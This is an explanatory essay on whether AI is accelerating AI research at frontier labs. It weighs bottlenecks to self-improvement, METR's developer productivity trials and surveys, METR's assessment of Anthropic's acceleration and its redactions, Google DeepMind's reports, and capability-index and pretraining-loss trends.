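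How long a round of self-improvement takes depends on what the lab is improving. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to develop and use, and a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of the system. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a lab's kernels already use half of its chips' capacity, better kernels can run at most twice as fast. Kernels are among the things agents improve best, so the early gains from automation could be a spurt that ends when such improvements run out.

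Ord describes a plausible course for an explosion with these limits. Growth speeds up while agents take over from people and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, capability keeps growing at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and eventually levels off as the lab approaches the limits of its chips, data or algorithms. Nobody knows how high that level would be. Ord also warns that unlimited efficiency wouldn't necessarily produce an AI that is good at everything, since current training methods work best where a program can score the answer.

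*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. When research is already fast, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration, and rising difficulty can later end it. In the model, labs that use one another's improvements can accelerate together even if none could do so alone. This complicates the objection, because acceleration would then depend on ideas spreading between labs, and a lab that kept its discoveries secret might slow overall progress, including its own.

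A lab can't avoid these delays just by adding agents. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person a working day, so expert-level agents could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that such agents would need no more compute to run than today's.

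In the simple growth model, doubling the number of researchers from 10 million to 20 million speeds up progress by the same proportion as doubling it from 10 to 20. The economist Philip Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into separate tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but that these limits could delay it.

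### Erdil's scepticism

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, and Tamay Besiroglu assessed nine reasons why AI might not cause explosive growth across the whole economy. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, and that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would slow production. Erdil and two colleagues later surveyed estimates of the returns to research. According to Whitfill and Wu, they found that returns might be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

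Erdil has also written about data as a possible limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a program can check their answers, and much of AI research is similar. In fields such as biology, models may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

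### Chips, power and the wider economy

A lab that can't accelerate on software alone might still accelerate if AI also helped produce more and better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field speed up research in others and higher output pays for more research. Either effect can help offset diminishing returns. In a simple simulation that fully automated software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years.

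The result partly supports the objection, because the explosion needs little automation outside software. But it also makes the explosion depend on the rest of the economy, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow. Forethought's earlier article *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* shows the same trade-off. It gives about a 50 percent chance that better software could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The feedback loops that are more likely to work are also slower, because a lab can use better software almost at once, while Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

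Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months, but they warn that shortages of power or capital could slow this growth. Local opposition is already an obstacle in the United States, where it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Capacity is still growing rapidly, but the cancellations show that people outside the labs can restrict an input the labs need.

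Slower compute growth would hold back a lab's research even if its agents kept improving. With Greenblatt's weights, a lab whose compute stopped tripling each year would need to multiply its researcher uplift by about 2.5 every year to replace the lost growth in research effort. If experiments must keep pace with the largest models and labour can't substitute for experiments, no amount of uplift would make up for the lost compute growth.

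## Speedups of individual workers, as reported and as measured

The calculations of a lab's overall pace all start from researcher uplift, which Kwa could only infer from how much code Anthropic produces. A more direct method is to time people doing some tasks with AI and others without it. METR did this in early 2025, and the result surprised the participants and others.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

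Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own times.

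Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI couldn't make the result look better by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier studies found gains of 14 to 51 percent by counting lines of code or finished changes, which longer code and split jobs can inflate. Other studies timed people on artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, which probably resembled the models' training data.

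The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts, who expected cuts of 39 and 38 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was wide, from 2 to 39 percent longer, but even the lower end is a slowdown. After the study, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

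The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the study used models from early 2025. It also involved developers who knew far more about their code than any model could draw on. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up new projects or work on unfamiliar code. The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed matters more today, because staff's reports of their own productivity are still a main source of evidence about how much AI speeds up work inside the labs.

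### Why the developers misjudged the effect

The developers misjudged how AI would change the time their jobs took, but they had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. Their predictions correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it.

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more than the time they saved on writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code.

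Developers probably noticed the time AI saved more easily than the time it wasted. A developer remembers the function that appeared in ten seconds, but may not add up the minutes lost to suggestions that didn't work. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls often turning to social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though much less during the trial. Developers couldn't check their impressions against the facts, because each did each task only once.

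Kwa attributes part of the misjudgment to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. But the 44 percent of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Inexperience may still explain some of the error, since lab staff have had far more practice than that, but the trial offers little support for the idea.

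### The follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results that METR (2026) published in February. A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI.

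| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw figures don't establish that AI saved any time. But METR thinks the figures understate AI's effect, because the developers had begun to avoid working without AI.

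Some people refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving out even one task like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a ninth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer keeps the ninth task out of the trial, AI appears to make no difference.

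The second problem was that developers now ran agents in the background. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another for two hours may record those two hours for both tasks, which makes work with AI look slower than it is. There were also smaller problems: one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and others said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

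METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer that there is a speedup, describing the acceleration from recent models as material. The refusals show how much developers value AI, but they don't prove that it makes them faster, since many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

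### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, with Claude Mythos Preview, they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In the same hours, that means spending 75 percent less time on each piece of work, a far larger saving than any in METR's trials. The tools were newer and the users more expert than in those trials, so some of the difference is probably real. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's findings as a reason, but considers the claim plausible.

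*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the meaning of the fourfold figure is unclear. Read strictly, it means that Anthropic would get as much done without any AI if every employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. Redwood Research guesses that the figure in this sense was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, but has low confidence in both numbers.

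Other readings give different numbers. Anthropic could ask how many more people it would have to hire without AI. That number would be higher, because a larger team is less useful than an equally skilled team that works faster. Or it could ask how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand, but the answer would be weak evidence of whether the work was worth doing.

### Time, volume and value

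A METR note on task substitution (2026) shows how much such measures can differ for the same worker. In its example, scaled up here to a full week, an engineer works 40 hours, half on short documents that take an hour each and half on code changes that take five hours each, and so produces 20 documents and four code changes. An AI agent then cuts each code change to one hour but does not help with documents. The engineer still divides the week equally and now produces 20 of each.

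| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of code | 4 changes | 20 changes | 5.0 times |
| Time needed for the new week's work | 120 hours | 40 hours | 3.0 times |
| Value of a week's work | 8.9 | 20 | 2.2 times |
| Time needed for the old week's work | 40 hours | 24 hours | 1.7 times |

The value row assumes that a week's work is worth the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so the engineer needs both, and each extra code change adds less value than the one before.

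The engineer could honestly report any of these gains, from 1.7 to 5. Timing the old work understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Timing the new work overstates it, since it credits AI with saving 80 hours that nobody would have spent. The gain in value lies between the two if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that they know how much it helps.

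The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher could report being 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters, AI has added almost nothing to the value of that work.

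That is almost exactly the median in Anthropic's poll. Anthropic tried to exclude such cases by asking only about projects that people would have pursued even without AI. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the work they do now, including tasks they took on because of AI.

Economists have found the same gap between volume and results outside the labs. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent. Those developers produced only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases than developers without AI. More apps appeared in app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

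Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but code review became a bottleneck that offset some of the gain. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck. But app downloads are a poor guide to the value of research code. People have limited attention for new apps, no matter how many appear, while one successful experiment can make up for a lab's hundred failures.

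### What other workers say about speed and value

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported value was 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question.

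In one wording, METR asked how long it would have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. A third wording put the first comparison as a fraction. Answers to the first and third should have matched, but they differed meaningfully. People seem to have only a rough idea of the quantity METR wanted to measure.

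METR lists other reasons for caution. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It believed that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and suspected that the gain there was more in quantity than in value.

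Respondents also said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. If respondents overestimate by a similar proportion every year, the multipliers are too high, but their growth could still be right. Growth matters more to the objection from automated research, because the argument depends on each generation of models helping more than the last.

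Developers in the first trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the true figure. If the other estimates were too high by the same proportion, Anthropic's fourfold speedup would fall to 2.7, which is still substantial, and a twofold gain in METR's survey would fall to 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from people with different tools and jobs, but the trial shows that errors this large can occur.

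### A survey that may have erred the other way

Staff surveys don't always exaggerate what AI can do. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The company relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model couldn't automate research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available covered every probability under 50 percent, so respondents who saw almost no chance gave the same answer as those who thought the odds were nearly even. Staff read in the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a particular risk level, and the label on the main table referred to capabilities "we don't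 expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

Five employees nevertheless chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they had meant, which could have pressured them to lower their estimates, though METR had no evidence that it did. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR said Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

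METR also doubted that employees could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based that judgment on its own tests and months of public use because it found the survey inadequate.

The two Anthropic surveys asked about different things, and a lab could easily improve both. METR recommends neutral wording, larger samples and letting respondents enter any percentage. For productivity, it suggests asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or the company's own productivity researchers. They may have thought harder about the answer than an engineer who enjoys using the tools, because their decisions about AI spending depend on what the company gets for its money.

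### Designs that could still work

Better surveys would still measure opinions, so METR has been looking for experiments that people are willing to join. It suggested shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade developers to work without AI for a few days. It also considered assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or for none. Participants could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

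Another possible measure is how much money people would give up to keep AI tools. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep them for a month. This is weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. METR proposes also asking employers, and taking the tools away from some respondents for a month so that the question isn't hypothetical.

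The most promising results so far come from giving every participant the same task. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

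This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody chooses which tasks to submit, and counting only active human time accounts for agents that run in the background. If METR repeated the comparison with each new model, it could track how quickly uplift was growing, which neither of its earlier trials could do with any precision.

But the pilot compared one model with another, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Making a program run faster is also the kind of work that agents do best, so the difference between the two models might be much smaller in work that calls for more judgment. It would be a mistake to take the twofold gain that workers reported in March and multiply it by 1.8.

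A frontier lab could run a similar comparison on real research by giving a new model to a random half of its staff a few weeks before the rest. The delay would slow the lab's progress somewhat, but the lab would learn what the model added to work that matters to it. This would still measure only individuals, and METR points out that a worker's gain in value excludes changes in how a company organises its research and whatever agents contribute on their own. A lab can therefore learn less about its progress from timing employees as it hands more work over entirely to agents.

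## Whether whole labs are moving faster

Researchers can measure how quickly a lab's models improve instead of timing its employees. If the models now gain twice as much ability each year as they used to, the lab is moving about twice as fast, regardless of how its staff divide the work with AI.

### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track models' progress for long. Today's models answer nearly every question on many tests that were hard a few years ago, and earlier models would have failed any test hard enough to challenge today's. A capability index avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI publishes a well-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

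Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to build a mathematics index on a scale comparable with the ECI. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. If a is 1, a model one unit above the question gets it right 73 percent of the time, and a model two units above it 88 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. Because some models have taken both old and new tests, the method can compare models that never took the same one. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

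This scale has no natural unit, which makes acceleration hard to measure. Researchers can be fairly sure that one model is better than another, but whether a gain from 140 to 150 is as large as one from 130 to 140 depends on assumptions in the formula. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 160, so the second year's gain is twice the first. If the hardest questions are closer together in difficulty than the formula assumes, the last score might be 152 instead, and the second year's gain would be 12 points, only slightly more than the first year's 10.

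An index also covers only what its benchmarks cover, mostly tasks with answers that a program can check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far labs have automated their real work. Benchmarks can't show whether capabilities are accelerating more than safety research, or whether people can still oversee the process. Better chips, new staff and AI assistance can all raise an index's score, so a higher score doesn't show what caused the increase.

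### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, combines an index with much information that outsiders never see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave them data on each stage of training, the compute it used, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment from labs, although the labs do give it free use of their models.

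Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny says Anthropic had made roughly two years of past progress in one year.

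The interval makes this figure look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the index alone can't rule out that Anthropic has hardly accelerated.

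When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would make 1.4 more trustworthy than 1.9, while the second would presumably make it less so.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress has become faster or just took one large step. Claude Mythos Preview stands out so much among the public models that the others could fit two lines with the same slope, one before it and one after. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it dated by when most employees could use them. Including the newest of these made a lasting change more plausible and gave a higher estimate than the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. But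 METR warns that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the contrast.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fitted quite well if the later slope was about 1.6 times the earlier one. This matters to the objection because a steeper slope could be the start of compounding progress, even though a single jump, from a larger model for example, wouldn't compound.

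| Analysis of progress since late 2025 | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay's fit with a jump, and ten weeks' delay before the slope changes | 1.69 times |

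All of these figures describe tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for labs to train for. Agents have done much worse on open research questions. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at making a program efficient but much more slowly at deciding which program to write. The gains still help labs, which have a lot of well-specified work, but they may not extend to the judgment that people still supply.

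### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A lab's compute grows every year, so compute could explain why progress sped up only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. METR compared Anthropic's records of training compute with the change in the company's progress and was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. A third, quoted by dprkay, favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic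 redacted.

METR's finding about compute is also limited to the compute that trains models, whereas labs use most of their research compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. This follows roughly from Greenblatt's weights, which Tadepalli uses. When labour and compute rise by the same proportion, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

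The extra chips would still be a consequence of AI, since the lab would have had less reason to use them without it. But the distinction between AI's direct contribution and that of the chips matters to the objection from automated research, in which a lab improves without waiting for anyone else. If more than half of the acceleration came from other sources, mostly additional chips, the lab still had to buy those chips, and someone could restrict its access to them.

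Even if METR is right about the 80 percent, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth in capability, and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important and compute grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of improvement requires nine times as much labour. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

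Cotra allows for different shares and for causes other than AI, and gets a range of about 4 to 9. She then raises this to roughly 10, because a faster lab uses up the easy ideas sooner and so needs ever more labour to maintain its new pace. Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the researcher uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output in the spring. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.5 would make methods improve about 1.7 times as fast. If methods supply half of the growth, total progress would be 1.3 times as fast. Uplift may have risen steeply between spring and October, as the share of research that Claude led certainly did. If uplift didn't rise steeply, either AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks or the index exaggerates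 the acceleration. The 1.3 figure is close to the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models, so the smaller estimates of uplift and acceleration are at least consistent with each other.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers which redactions were important, but not what had been removed. It said readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

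Some readers suspect that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the index does, and Mowshowitz thinks METR implied as much. They may be right, since METR settled on a doubling even though the index allowed much lower figures. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to combine them. The evidence may therefore be suggestive but not decisive.

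Anthropic had reasons to want either result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down, and under its safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI is a warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not biased towards finding one.

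### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic knew with what it told the public. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described this to investors as a belief that the research was not yet twice as fast.

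The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

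Anthropic's public statement accurately gave its central estimate but left out the most important uncertainty. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

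Before this dispute, METR (2026) had objected in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it could do all of it. By August, Anthropic was estimating the acceleration, which is an improvement, but outsiders learned how close the estimate was to the threshold only because METR had read the private version.

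### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speedup in the lab's AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the lab credited to more compute and organisational investment.

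On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he considers recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term to mean AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. He didn't claim that the process runs on its own, and he said people would keep overseeing it (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

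The two statements can both be true. As improvements get harder to find, a lab needs increasing research effort to keep the same pace. If AI supplies much of the extra effort, it is a major factor in the lab's progress even though the pace hasn't changed. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking later. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and its October report covered only Argon, the first.

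Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with the quick releases, but the releases are poor evidence of faster progress. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so a lab could release several of them in a few weeks without advancing much between the first and the last. In its study of trends, Epoch AI drew lines between successive record scores so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

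### Whether the labs differ or the measures do

There is some reason to think that Anthropic really has gained more from AI than Google DeepMind. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), an employee who had worked on training models at Google DeepMind said that Google didn't prioritise agentic coding while it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. Anthropic, by contrast, has reorganised much of its engineering around its coding agent. So frontier labs adopt AI at different speeds, even though all of them could have started right away.

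But the measures also differ. Google DeepMind's 88 percent is based on how often a person was involved in a code change, not how long the person spent on it, so it is weaker evidence about speed than it seems. An engineer who steers ten agents is involved in every change and may still finish far more work than before. Anthropic's nearest figure, the 26 percent of research and development that Claude led in August, covers tasks of all kinds, which people still supervised, and the two percentages can't be converted into each other.

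The two indices are hardly more comparable. METR's results for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about difficulty, so Anthropic could show almost no acceleration under one set of assumptions, and Google DeepMind might show some under another. dprkay suggests that such indices may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to new models and labs train models with benchmarks in mind. A single score above the trend is also ambiguous, because later models can change how it is read. Mythos Preview looked like a one-off step until METR could see the models that followed it, and the same may be true of how Argon looks in a year.

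So the labs probably differ, but by less than "twice as fast" and "no significant speedup" suggest. To measure the difference, someone would have to score both labs' internal models on the same index.

### Public trends as a check

Epoch AI published its analysis of public trends in April 2026, more than six months before METR's assessment. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, to data on four measures. It tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following months. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models was higher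 and two to three times as steep.

This confirms that progress on well-specified tasks has accelerated, and not only in one company's data. But the acceleration began in 2024, when agents were too weak to help AI researchers much. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and accompanying changes, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning. An index can therefore start to rise twice as fast because of one good idea from human researchers, without AI speeding up AI research.

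Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, with no outside tools. Labs haven't focused their recent training on these conditions, which may explain the difference, although the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which supports METR's caution about applying its result beyond tasks with clear answers.

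Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that METR measured the benefits of large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. In response to METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the public ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. The 2024 break was in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but their progress also became about twice as fast in late 2025. Each lab has therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not advancing four times as fast as it was before 2024.

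This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation because the cause it proposes has already doubled one lab's pace. It also fits METR's judgment that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view.

Pretraining loss would help to separate the two explanations because it is measured before any reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven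 times as fast.

Reasoning training can't directly explain a change at that stage. Something else sped up at OpenAI in early 2026, at about the time its researchers began to rely heavily on agents. But larger training runs also reduce loss, as would more code in the training data, and only a few models came after the break. The sevenfold change also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss and ability are on different scales. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's index scores have had only one break, in 2024, the recent fall in loss hasn't yet shown up as a second break.

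Anthropic replied with its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the stage where reasoning models made their gains. A lab would therefore need both loss and an index to see where its progress comes from.

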